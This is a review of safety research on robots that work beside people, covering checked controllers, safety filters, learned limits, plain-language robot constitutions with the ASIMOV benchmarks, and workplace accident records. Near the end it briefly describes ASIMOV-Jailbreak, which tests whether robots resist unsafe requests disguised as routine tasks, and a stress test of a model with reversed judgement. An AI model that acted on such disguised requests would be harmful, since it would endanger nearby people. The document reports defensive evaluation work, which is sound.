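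### A checked controller for a welding cell

Some rules concern what mode a machine should be in, and only indirectly how it moves. Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, studied a manufacturing cell at a British company where an operator, a robot arm and a spot welder work on the same parts. In the existing cell, two sensors trigger an emergency stop if someone approaches the welder or reaches into the workbench while the machines are active. Gleirscher and Calinescu, at the University of York, wanted a controller that could respond less drastically and then resume the work. They developed it in four steps:

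1. They described the work as a set of states and actions. The operator can be at the table, at the shared bench, in the cell or at the welding spot, and the range finder reads "far", "near" or "close".
2. They listed the hazards and the response to each. If the operator enters the safeguarded area while the machines are active, the welder must switch off and the robot must start adjusting its speed to the person's distance. If the operator comes close to the welding spot, the robot must stop as well.
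3. They added these responses to the description, along with probabilities for events such as human errors and sensor faults.
4. A program called a model checker explored the possible sequences of events and selected a controller that met the safety requirements while interrupting the work as little as possible.

The resulting controller follows readable rules of the form "if X then Y". In the accompanying guidance, *Verification of deciding requirements*, Gleirscher and Calinescu list the assumptions behind the check. The sensors must be dependable, the machines must respond to signals within milliseconds, and there must be "no outrageous or miraculous operator behaviour". The model can include a faulty range finder that misses a person, but only if an engineer has thought of that fault and estimated how often it happens.

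Operators work in the real cell, but the check represents them only as probabilities, and the guidance leaves trials in the actual cell for later. The model must also stay simple because the number of combinations grows quickly. The published evaluation covered up to seven hazards at once. A model of this size can distinguish "near" from "close", but it has no state for an operator who is close and losing their balance.

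The method also lists what the arm can do, such as moving to the table or grabbing the left workpiece. A learned controller may do something not on the list, and if it does, a check of the whole process would no longer apply. The rules that switch off the welder or stop the robot would still work, because they do not depend on how the arm moves.

### Finishing the task and finishing it safely

Developers usually rank learned controllers by how often they complete a task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured what such rankings leave out by scoring every run of existing simulated tasks against written rules. Contact forces had to stay below 200 newtons, objects outside the task could not shift by more than 5 millimetres, and the robot could not tilt an object by more than 15 degrees while carrying it. The researchers wrote the rules in a temporal logic, a language for stating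 that a condition holds throughout a run. The logic also gives the distance from the limit at the worst moment, so a contact of 500 newtons counts as a much larger violation than one of 201.

Each of the 15 tabletop controllers that completed more than 90% of its tasks broke a rule in 18% to 28% of runs. In kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of each controller's successful runs were unsafe. The kitchen controller with the highest success rate, 82%, followed the rules in only half of its runs. The simulated scenes contained no people, and the 200-newton limit comes from the standard for contact with people, so these figures do not estimate how often a worker would get hurt. In a small trial with a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

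In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every controller broke a rule. Perhaps all the controllers share a fault, or perhaps the task can't be done without the contact that the rule forbids. Fan and colleagues had already exempted some tasks from certain rules. For example, the tilt rule does not apply to putting a wine bottle in a rack, because the robot has to tilt the bottle. Someone who understood both the task and the purpose of the rule had to notice that the exemption was needed.

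Fan and colleagues also used their written rules to choose training examples. They scored 1,600 runs by π0.5 and formed 607 pairs of successful runs, each with one safe and one unsafe run from the same starting position. After further training to prefer the safe run in each pair, the controller stayed within the rules in 90.8% of runs on average, up from 85.0%. Its success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Training on success scores alone could not have produced this preference, because both runs in every pair had succeeded.

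In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing robots working beside people, though no real person took part. Some of their 75 simulated tasks include a human figure, and others include realistic hands holding objects that the robot must avoid. They trained several controllers on nearly 20,000 collision-free demonstrations. The best, π0.5, succeeded in 83% to 89% of runs with the human figure but only 51% to 59% of runs with the hands.

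Collisions caused a minority of these failures. In the hardest tasks with hands, π0.5 failed in 49% of runs, but collisions ended only 10% of runs. In the other failed runs that Cui and colleagues examined, robots hesitated until time ran out, got stuck in awkward positions or picked up the wrong object. A worker would prefer any of these to being hit by the arm, though a robot that freezes while holding one end of a heavy load creates a different danger. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation cannot fully capture unpredictable human behaviour.

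### Misreading the scene or breaking the rule

According to the third prediction, a written rule works only for a user who can already recognise the cases it names. If so, filter failures should come from errors in perceiving the scene, not from errors in calculation. *VLSA*'s explanation of its remaining collisions supports this, as does a comparison in *LIBERO-Safety*. Planning software that received the exact positions of all objects completed 87% of the hardest tasks with hands and never collided, while π0.5, working from camera images, collided in 10%.

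Zhang and colleagues provide less direct support. A controller trained in simple rooms without the hazards they had designed had an average cost of 5.0 in the search task, compared with 1.9 for one trained with those hazards, though the written conditions were the same. A controller evidently learns little from a rule unless its training includes enough situations in which the rule applies.

The results of *Your Model Already Knows* complicate this. The paper's comparison filter got the obstacle's identity and position from the simulator, so it was very unlikely to choose the wrong object. When the obstacles were stationary, the robot still collided in 21% of runs on average. Some of these collisions probably involved the elbow and other parts of the arm that the formula left out. An incomplete rule can therefore fail even when the robot has recognised the case correctly.

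Learned controllers can also fail to act on information they already contain. According to *Act on What You See*, vision-language-action models encode the difference between pedestrians and objects, and signs of a coming collision, but training them to copy demonstrations does not turn this information into suitable movements. A robot run by such a model may therefore still hit someone. A filter satisfies its formula by solving a small calculation, so the prediction fits filters better than learned controllers.

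To separate the two causes properly, researchers could run the same filter twice, once with positions from cameras and once with exact positions from the simulator, protecting the whole arm both times. That test would still involve an easy kind of case, because software can measure a carton's outline and "nearest obstacle" has a clear definition. None of these experiments required a robot to recognise that a person was unsteady, distracted or in pain.

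### What a correction does to a learned movement

Engineers can test a robot version of the fifth prediction, that explicit control of the parts damages a skilled movement, by running the same controller with its filter on and off. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, ran this test on a real arm that had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer. An object blocked the direct path every time, and no person was involved. They used two models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, with 20 runs for each combination. Every version trained on 200 demonstrations, and for the versions in the last two rows of the table, some of these showed different routes. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

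| Demonstrations and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct routes, no filter | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Direct routes, filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied routes, filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Routes around obstacles, filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The robot hit the obstacle in every run without the filter, even when it completed the task, and never hit it with the filter. But in three of the four cases it completed fewer tasks with the filter, which had pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations did not cover, and the controller did not move the arm back toward the goal. Part of the drop may reflect a harder task, since the robot could no longer push through the obstacle. But the last two rows show that the same models could get around the obstacle after better training.

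The demonstrations of varied routes contained no blocked paths; people guided the arm to the goal along curves or to one side. What the controller learned also carried over to other tasks. Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on demonstrations of avoiding obstacles with the sponge and ordinary demonstrations with the drawer. It then closed the drawer in 65% of runs, compared with 5% after training on ordinary demonstrations alone.

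π0.5 still needed the filter after training on varied routes. When Huang and colleagues switched the filter off, the model collided in 20% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% of runs with unfamiliar ones. The filter's perfect record is limited evidence of its reliability. It follows the same method as *VLSA*'s filter, which failed to prevent collisions in nearly a third of simulated runs, and a single prominent obstacle on a tabletop is easy to perceive correctly.

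*VLSA*'s results show the same kind of damage in longer tasks. The filter raised the overall success rate but lowered it from 54% to 46% in the group with the longest tasks. After avoiding an obstacle, the arm was sometimes higher than it had usually been in training, and its movements became erratic.

The robot version of the prediction therefore holds when training covers too few routes, and broader training can repair much of the damage.

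A correction can also fail because it accounts only for the next step. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a safe movement can still lead to a dead end. In its simplest form, the paper's remedy multiplies the controller's probability for a movement by the chance of finishing the task safely afterwards. Suppose a controller gives a 60% probability to driving straight on and 30% to turning, but the chance of finishing safely is 10% after driving straight on and 70% after turning. The products are 0.06 and 0.21, so the robot should turn.

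A robot can rarely calculate that chance in time, so Nguyen and colleagues' program checks whether the robot is about to repeat a movement that has just failed or caused a collision. If so, the program compares about a dozen alternatives. In six simulated settings, this reduced safety costs by 1.9% to 57.5%, and success rates stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original rates. A method that checked only the next movement reduced safety costs by 36% to 88%, but its success rates fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points, and it often lowered costs by ending runs early.

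Nguyen and colleagues ran their experiments in a simulator, with no physical robot or people. The simulator gave their program the distance to the target and signaled when a movement had caused harm. A robot beside a worker would have to measure the distance and detect harm itself, and a wince may be the only sign that the worker has been hurt.

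## Robot experiments with limits learned from people and rules in plain language

Most people can recognize a wince or see when an open bag of sweets is about to spill, but few could write a formula for either. A robot can instead learn such limits from people, who may demonstrate a task, push the robot when it goes wrong or label pictures of failures. Engineers can also state the limits in ordinary words and have a model interpret them.

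### Inferring a prohibition from a detour

If everyone who carries a tray across a workshop takes a longer path than necessary, something on the shorter path is probably off limits. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) turns this idea into a calculation. The robot is given a description of the task, such as reaching the bench with as little walking as possible, and looks for the prohibition that would make the observed paths most probable.

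Suppose there are three routes, 4, 6 and 7 metres long, and five people all take the 6-metre route. People prefer short routes but do not always choose the shortest, so let the probability of each route be proportional to e^−length, with the length in metres.

| Forbidden routes | Chance that one person takes the 6-metre route | Chance that all five do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.002% |
| 4 metres | 73% | 21% |
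| 4 and 7 metres | 100% | 100% |

Forbidding the shortest route makes the five journeys about ten thousand times more probable. Forbidding the 7-metre route as well explains them perfectly, but by that logic the best explanation would always forbid everything that nobody did. Researchers therefore look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations well, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes.

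That remedy has a drawback for safety, because the robot can learn about a hazard from people's journeys only if the hazard lies on a path they would otherwise want to take. If a 20-metre route leads through the paint shop, people avoid it because it is long, whether or not the fumes are dangerous, so the robot cannot learn about the fumes from their journeys.

The calculation also doesn't show what is wrong with the 4-metre route. Perhaps it passes close behind a seated worker and crosses a loose cable. "Keep away from seated workers" and "do not cross cables" both rule it out, so they fit the five journeys equally well. If the robot adopts the rule about workers, it will drive over the cable once the worker leaves. Polanyi saw the same gap in teaching by pointing. More demonstrations would help only if they distinguished between the two rules, for instance by showing which way people walk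 when the chair is empty.

People may also simply dislike the short route and use it only when they are in a hurry. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference* notes that different combinations of goals and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, which is why most methods assume that the goals are known. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the ambiguity grows without this assumption. A standard method can recover the goals of unrestricted demonstrators, apart from differences that do not affect their behaviour, but it cannot do this once a constraint actually holds them back. For example, recordings of nurses who always push beds at the maximum permitted speed do not show how much faster they would like to go. A robot that inferred the wrong preference might behave badly in a hospital with a different limit.

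### Pushing a robot to correct it

Someone who grabs a robot's arm and moves it usually has a reason. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) had the robot treat a push as evidence of what the person wanted. According to the paper, engineers had generally treated such pushes as disturbances. A robot might yield safely during the push, but it went back to its original behaviour when the person let go.

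In a simple version of this method, the robot gives each possible movement a cost, which is a weighted sum of features such as the height of the tool and its closeness to a person. After a push, it adjusts each weight:

new weight = old weight − rate × (feature after the push − feature before the push)

Suppose a robot carries the wrench 1.4 metres above the floor and comes half a metre inside a one-metre circle around the worker. The worker pushes the arm down to 1.1 metres, which also moves it 0.1 metres further away. If both weights start at zero and the rate is 2, the weight on height rises to 0.6 and the weight on closeness to 0.2. The robot will now carry tools lower and keep further from people, although the worker may have cared only about height.

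Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning and try to reduce it, since people often push imprecisely. One remedy is to assume each push is meant to correct a single feature and to adjust only the weight of the feature the push changed most. They found that learning from pushes improved the robot's performance and people's satisfaction with it.

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) studies corrections that make sense only together. A worker might push the arm up to clear a lamp and then down on the other side. If the robot learned from each push separately, the two changes to its preferred height could cancel out, and it would head for the lamp again next time.

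The adjusted weights express preferences, which a robot may give up for something else, such as a faster route. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), a paper on robots that give physical care, separates preferences from limits. When the robot cuts something with a knife, a hard constraint, expressed as a barrier function, keeps it at least 10 centimetres from the person. The robot may violate soft constraints, such as not blocking the view of someone watching television, when safety requires it.

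It seems reasonable to let a push on the robot change a soft constraint, but letting one change a hard constraint would be reckless because the strongest push may come from a worker who has tripped.

A push is probably the clearest sign of discomfort that a robot with force sensors can detect. If a patient pushes away the arm washing them, the robot should stop first and only then take account of what it has learned. But patients push only after the discomfort has begun, and some are too weak or too polite to push.

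### A filter that learned from spilled sweets

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a safety filter for a failure that is hard to define in a formula. A robot arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Its cameras could not show where the sweets lay inside the bag, and even with that information, an engineer would have struggled to model how the gripper, the soft bag and the sweets affect one another.

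The researchers trained the filter in four steps:

1. They recorded the arm handling the bag 1,300 times. In 1,000 recordings it moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag without a spill, and in 150 it spilled sweets on the table.
2. A world model, a program that predicts how the scene will change after a given movement, learned from these recordings.
3. The researchers labelled the images that showed a spill, and a classifier learned to tell them from the others.
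4. Another program practised inside the world model, where spills cost nothing, and learned which situations would end in a spill whatever the robot did.

The fourth step uses this formula:

*V*(now) = the smaller of *ℓ*(now) and the best *V* that the robot can reach next

Here *ℓ* is the classifier's score, which is positive when no spill is visible and negative when one is. Suppose the score is either +1 or −1. Just after someone has yanked the bag up by its closed end, no sweets have reached the table, so *ℓ* is +1. But every available movement leads to a spill, so the best next value is −1 and *V* is already −1. If the robot is only holding the closed end, it can still lower the bag, so *V* is +1. Fifteen times a second, the filter predicted *V* for each proposed movement and substituted a safer movement if the value was too low.

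The researchers labelled only images in which sweets had already spilled, not the warning signs, and the program worked backwards to the point at which a spill became unavoidable. They tested the same idea in a simulation in which the robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. In one run, the filter flagged a failure as unavoidable at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier registered it only at step 28, when they had fallen. An engineer can therefore make up for some of the cues that experts leave off their lists, provided that people can recognise the failure itself.

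The simulated robot was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not to knock them over, so an ordinary rule against collisions would have made the task impossible. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with a method that estimates the risk of failure and blocks movements above a chosen level. Each version had 50 runs:

| Method | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did not finish |
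|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk limit of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk limit of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Learned filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Tightening the risk limit mostly stopped the robot from working. With the learned filter, the robot kept working but still knocked over a block in one run out of five.

In the first test on the real arm, a person steered the robot by remote control while the filter corrected their movements. The filter overrode the person when they pulled the closed end of the bag up sharply, slowed them down when they swung the bag from side to side, and did not interfere when they lifted the bag safely by its open end.

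The filter then supervised a controller that had learned a bad way to lift the bag, and reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, or from 11 in 15 to 4 in 15. In three of those four, the robot spilled less than 5% of the sweets, whereas without the filter it often spilled about 85%. The filter also did not interfere with a good controller, which spilled only one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. These results are encouraging for sweets, but with only 15 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the bad controller's failure rate with the filter is about 8% to 55%.

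### From spilled sweets to pain and lost balance

None of these robots had to recognise that a person was hurt, hesitant or falling. The method should suit falls in one respect, because an observer who cannot describe the first signs of lost balance can still label the moment when somebody hits the floor. But an engineer cannot collect 150 real falls the way one can collect 150 spills of Skittles. Volunteers could stumble in a safety harness, though people who expect to stumble may move differently. People also vary more than bags of Skittles, and the world model would have to predict how a person reacts to the robot.

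The person in contact with the robot can label pain better than an observer can. The volunteers in Behrens and colleagues' pinching experiments pressed a switch when the pressure began to hurt. If the researchers had filmed the volunteers' faces instead of covering their eyes with sleep masks, the recordings would have shown which expressions went with the start of pain. A detector trained on such recordings would still miss people who hide pain or feel none.

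Marra and colleagues' handover robot came closest to recognising hesitation in contact, because it learned to keep hold of the box through taps and false starts. Its labels also came from the people involved, who said aloud when a pull was real. These announcements are useful for training because people know what they intend, but a worker who is unsure whether to take the wrench may have no intention to announce.

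### Bad habits and sealed bags

Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad controller on 100 demonstrations in which an expert steered the robot arm to grasp a bag of sweets by its closed end and lift it. None of the demonstrations contained a spill, because a hidden seal inside the opening kept the sweets in. The controller later copied the lift on bags without a seal and kept spilling the sweets.

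The prediction that examples pass on more than instructions therefore holds here, but the result is unwelcome. Every demonstration ended well, so someone who checked only the outcomes in the recordings would have approved them all. A human apprentice might have asked why the sweets stayed in the bag, but the controller could not ask, and the pictures did not show the seal.

Some factory habits are safe only under unstated conditions. An experienced worker may hand a tool blade-first to a colleague who always wears thick gloves, and a robot that learned from recordings of the two of them would do the same with a visitor.

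Examples can also pass on something useful that nobody has stated, as Huang and colleagues' demonstrations of varied routes did.

Bad examples can help or harm learning, depending on how the engineer labels them. The 150 recordings of spills improved the filter because people had marked them as failures. A controller trained to copy the same recordings would have learned to spill. Learning from examples therefore requires at least explicit knowledge of which examples to imitate and which to avoid.

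A fair test of the prediction would compare the demonstrations with a written instruction, such as "lift the bag by its open end". Nakamura and colleagues did not make this comparison. The success of Biederman and Shiffrar's chick sheet suggests that the instruction would probably prevent most of the spills, though it leaves out how hard to grip and how fast to lift.

### How an inspector could check a learned limit

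The spill filter outputs a single number that an inspector can log and compare with a threshold. Internally, it represents what the robot sees as 98,304 numbers, none of which stands for "about to spill", so training has not produced a rule that anyone can read. The filter learned to recognise a coming spill from images that people had labelled, and training extended this ability to earlier moments that they did not label.

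For the simulated blocks, Nakamura and colleagues had a written definition of failure, which counted a red block as fallen if it was within one radian, about 57 degrees, of lying flat. The simulator could apply this definition because it had the exact angles. The robot had only camera images and readings from its own joints, so it needed a learned classifier to recognise the cases the definition covered.

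An inspector who can't read the limit can compare it with a known correct answer, if there is one. Nakamura and colleagues did this with a simulated car approaching a round obstacle. A computer can work out exactly when that car can no longer avoid a crash, but nobody can do the same calculation for a stumbling person. Their image-based filter missed about 1.4% of the positions where a crash was unavoidable, while a learned filter given the car's exact position missed 5%. However, the image-based filter raised more false alarms, and its emergency steering avoided a crash from 240 of 250 starting points, compared with 246 for the other filter.

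The inspector should also ask what the training recordings left out. When Nakamura and colleagues removed all right turns from the car's training data, the filter became too cautious, treating positions as hopeless if only a right turn could have saved the car. A gap in the examples of failure could cause the opposite error. For example, a filter trained without recordings of people with walking sticks might not react to a slip.

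An inspector can also test a filter by changing superficial details. The spill filter still worked with bags of a different colour and against a different background. For a filter that monitors people, the inspector would vary clothing, height and ways of walking, then cover one camera or disconnect one force sensor to see which inputs affect its output.

These checks show how the filter behaves in the cases tested, so the inspector has to repeat them whenever the developer retrains the filter. Nakamura and colleagues accept that even a perfect solution would protect the robot only from failures within its learned representation of the world. An inspector would also want a separate numeric limit on force, because that limit still works when the representation is wrong.

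### Writing a constitution for a robot

In 2009, roboticists explained why they could not build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind quote this reply in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and point out that language models have removed the obstacle, so a robot's constitution can now be written in ordinary sentences.

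Asimov started from three general laws. Sermanet and colleagues instead had models generate rules from particular situations:

1. They took ordinary pictures from videos of robots and people working in homes and offices.
2. A model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot or a chainsaw on a table.
3. An image generator, Imagen 3, made the change.
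4. Gemini invented several contexts for each picture. For each context it wrote good, bad and neutral instructions, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones.

Grasping a chainsaw to cut off a table leg is sensible for a demolition robot but alarming for a robot butler clearing the table. One of the resulting rules was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

The method produced far more rules than a constitution could include. In one version, a model condensed 765 rules into a 306-line document arranged by theme. Another version, which gave the best results, considered the rules one at a time and added a rule only if the constitution did not already cover it and adding it caused no ethical conflict.

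The researchers also had a model amend the rules. It invented a case in which following a rule led to a bad result, revised the rule to handle that case, and repeated this until it found no more such cases. For example, Asimov's first law forbids a robot from injuring a human being, which would stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. Such amendments raised one generated constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%, cutting its errors by more than a third.

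### What the ASIMOV scores measure

The scores come from ASIMOV, a set of benchmarks that the same researchers released. The model receives a description of a situation, sometimes with a picture, and an instruction. It must determine whether the instruction is undesirable or, if it is also given a constitution, whether the instruction violates that constitution. Its score is the share of its answers that match human judgement.

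Besides the edited pictures, the questions draw on hospital records and science fiction. Gemini turned 338,265 American emergency cases from 2023 into imagined scenes just before an injury, such as someone about to slice carrots on a slicer without its guard. The benchmark's evaluation set contains 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them.

With the best constitutions, models judged 84.3% of instructions correctly, a higher rate than with rules written by people or with no constitution. The researchers deliberately made some of the questions hard, so the error rate in everyday use might be lower. But Gemini wrote many of the questions, and a model may do better on situations that a similar model wrote. Sermanet and colleagues intended their constitutions for research, not for robots that need safety guarantees.

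The constitutions came entirely from the edited pictures, but they also improved scores on the questions about injuries. The rules must therefore have covered more than the situations they were derived from.

Developers can adapt a constitution to a workplace by editing the text. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that a factory might add a rule that robots freeze when people are around, while a hospital may need its robots to work close to people. Changing the spill filter's limit would instead require new labels and more training.

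### Newer results for Gemini Robotics

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a more recent Google system in which a language model plans tasks and passes instructions to a separate vision-language-action model, which moves the robot. The planning model did better than its predecessor and other leading models on two safety benchmarks, one for obeying physical constraints and one for detecting people nearby.

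Parada (2026) introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Asking could solve part of the handover problem. A robot that cannot judge a worker's grip can say "Have you got it?" and wait for an answer, which replaces a bodily cue with a spoken one. This won't help when a worker is losing their balance, because they won't have time to reply.

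Google released its next vision-language-action model in November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) claims that it improves dexterity, reliability and safety. *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests whether robots resist unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks. Google said its model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of such requests, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. The two figures may not come from the same test, because Google did not present 99.5% as a score on the new benchmark. It also described Argon as a simulation engine used in developing Gemini Robotics 2.5.

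Resistance to trickery protects people from malicious users, but it does little to protect an honest worker who trips after asking the robot for a wrench.

### From judging a scene to acting in contact

Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* says that a chatbot should refuse to give anyone a bomb recipe, whereas the safety of a robot's movement depends on the context. The article gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle. The same tilt that fills a mug will scald a hand that moves under the spout. A model might correctly classify the instruction "pour the tea" as harmless and then pour at the wrong moment. Google DeepMind (2026) also evaluates the two kinds of safety separately. Its model card reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 performs about as well as the general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash at avoiding harmful content, and lists the physical safety tests in their own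 right.

A description or a photograph also leaves out much of what matters when a robot touches an object. Gao and colleagues note that an image can show an object's shape without revealing its mass, its friction or whether something is touching it. They also warn that a closed gripper does not prove a secure grasp. ASIMOV's questions about pictures and injuries include no touch-sensor readings, so a high score cannot show that a model would recognise a loosening grip.

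Timing is also difficult. Hansen and Xu tested how precisely Gemini Robotics ER 2 could find important moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was right 91.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That error may be acceptable for pouring coffee, but two people could complete nearly two handovers in that time.

These models are better suited to hazards that develop slowly. In one example from Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a model watching a video identifies a risk of electric shock and puts the last chance to intervene at 3.5 seconds. However, the company cautions that its feature for stopping when people come near is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

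*On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) comes closer to testing written rules during physical contact. In its experiments, models that reason about physical forces controlled a robot. Adding Asimov's first law to their instructions reduced harmful uses of force but also inhibited helpful ones. A robot that steadies a falling patient has to grip firmly and perhaps pull hard, which out of context resembles an assault. A rule against causing injury can therefore make a robot too gentle when a person needs its force. Sermanet and colleagues' amended law, which includes an instruction to minimise harm, permits the firm grip in principle, but the model then has to judge how much force will do the least harm.

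### Do rules in words need a skilled reader?

Language models are the first machines on which the third prediction, about recognising the cases a rule names, can be tested with rules in plain language, because such rules have no effect on a conventional controller. Some of ASIMOV's questions test recognition directly by giving instructions, such as "place paper under this" and "place finger under this", whose danger can be judged only from the accompanying picture. A model that cannot recognise a press cannot apply a constitution's rule against crushing fingers to it.

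The higher score after amendment shows that wording matters too, which fits Polanyi's description of maxims. After about ten rounds, the rules tended to become general and wordy, with principles such as putting people's safety first replacing mentions of specific hazards such as chainsaws. A reader learns very little from such principles without already having good judgement.

Sermanet and colleagues also tested a model with its judgement reversed, telling it to call good things bad and bad things good but still to obey its constitution strictly. Long, detailed constitutions held up better than short ones, which depend more on the model's own judgement. Detailed rules can thus partly make up for bad judgement. This doesn't refute the prediction, because the model could still recognise a child or a lit stove. A proper test would give the same constitution to models that differ in how well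 they recognise the cases it covers.

The researchers asked models to give a reason for each verdict and cite the relevant rule. One model rejected an instruction to leave a kitchen with the stove on, citing its rule about fire and electricity. An inspector can check whether the cited rule fits the case, but a good fit does not prove that the rule produced the verdict. The same doubt applies to the reasons people gave in 1981 for their judgements of lifted weights.

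Engineers can avoid much of the interpretation by writing rules with numbers. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tests language models that direct a humanoid robot near people, using rules such as "IF human distance < 1.0 m THEN max speed = 30%". A depth camera sends the measured distance to both the model and a separate program that monitors compliance. The model does not have to decide what "close" means, so if it breaks the rule, it probably failed to follow it rather than to recognise that it applied. The camera is not safety-rated, so another rule requires the robot to stop if the camera disconnects. No equivalent sensor reading exists for "unsteady", so a rule that uses that word would have to rely on the model's own judgement.

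## Accident records, working robots and expert surveys

The written rules that have mattered most in robot accidents require people to stay out of a robot's reach until somebody has cut its power. They are much simpler than a rule like "stop if the worker is unsteady". Official records describe injuries that happened despite these rules, mostly involving older kinds of robot that had no means of sensing a person's physical state.

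### Deaths and injuries on record

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", and confirmed 41 robot-related deaths. In 32 of them, the robot made contact with the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance. The records include the maintenance task in 17 of those cases, and in 12 of these the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. Ten of the 41 descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or safety curtain.

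These figures are minimums, because Layne could count only what somebody had written in a short description. Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones, but the later descriptions are also fuller. The total also depends on the method. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) reports that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), where Layne works, had earlier counted 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne notes that there is no agreed definition of a robot and believes that 41 is probably too low.

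Injuries are far more common than deaths and mostly minor. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 cases, which the researchers accepted from 2,399 possible ones read by three reviewers. In 85% of the accepted cases, the worker missed no more than a week of work. The most common diagnoses were open wounds, bruises and sprained arms.

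Only 58% of the Ohio injuries came from contact with an object or equipment. Another 21% came from overexertion, such as straining a muscle while loading parts, and 11% from falls, slips and trips. The falls accounted for 30% of the costs, which matters because the force limits for collaborative robots do not cover loss of balance. But five falls in construction accounted for about half of those costs, and the records do not show how often a robot's movement caused the fall.

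The most serious injuries often involve hands. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) analyses 77 accidents that US employers reported as severe between 2015 and 2022. It recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities, and measures to make finger amputations less likely after contact. A camera that detects only a person's torso is therefore not enough, but locating a finger is still a measurement problem and requires no judgement about what the person intends.

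*Robots make workplaces safer but bring risks*, an article on the website of the industrial supplier MSC Direct, describes a study of 369 robot accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. In over half, the robot trapped a worker under or between its parts, and a third were collisions. The study linked most cases to workers' "irresponsible approaches". Another investigator might have attributed some of these accidents to the robot's failure to detect a person, so any list of causes partly reflects what the investigator thought a robot should be able to do.

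### Why the records cannot settle the question about learned controllers

Suresh and colleagues classed 76% of the Ohio claims as collaborative, but this is not a count of injuries from collaborative robots, because reviewers inferred the category from the type of task, such as assembly or welding. They worked from descriptions of one to three sentences, and in 55% of claims they could not tell whether the robot was in a cage. ISO/TS 15066, which sets force limits for collaborative robots, was published only three-quarters of the way through the study period.

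Layne thought that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots. Neither study sorted cases by whether the robot's movements were programmed or learned, and both study periods ended before companies used vision-language-action models commercially. The records therefore cannot show whether learned or programmed controllers are safer.

Accident records also lack a measure of exposure. The yearly number of Ohio claims fell by 51%, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. But they had no reliable employee numbers, so they could not calculate an injury rate. The fall could mean that robots became safer, that fewer people worked near them or that injured people were less likely to make a claim.

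### Machines that did not register a person

In January 1979, a fault in the inventory system at a Ford factory in Michigan meant Robert Williams had to fetch parts by hand. Posch (2026) recounts in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* that Williams climbed into a storage rack where one-ton transfer vehicles were still running, and one vehicle's arm crushed him from behind. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour.

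Two later deaths that Layne summarises involved machines with some sensing. In one, a robotic platform struck a worker after a light sensor was accidentally tripped. A simple light sensor detects a change in front of it, but not whether a person caused it. In the other, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed the worker. A human driver would have seen that the worker had not finished. But preventing this death did not require a theory of tacit cues, since locking off the power would have protected the worker whatever the forklift could sense.

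In 2023, a robot in South Korea reportedly killed a worker after mistaking him for a box. The robot may have been able to tell people from boxes and made an error, as that wording suggests, or it may have gripped whatever reached a certain position without classifying anything. Better training images might help in the first case, while the second would require a new sensor or a guard. An investigator would have to examine the robot's software and logs to know which failure had occurred.

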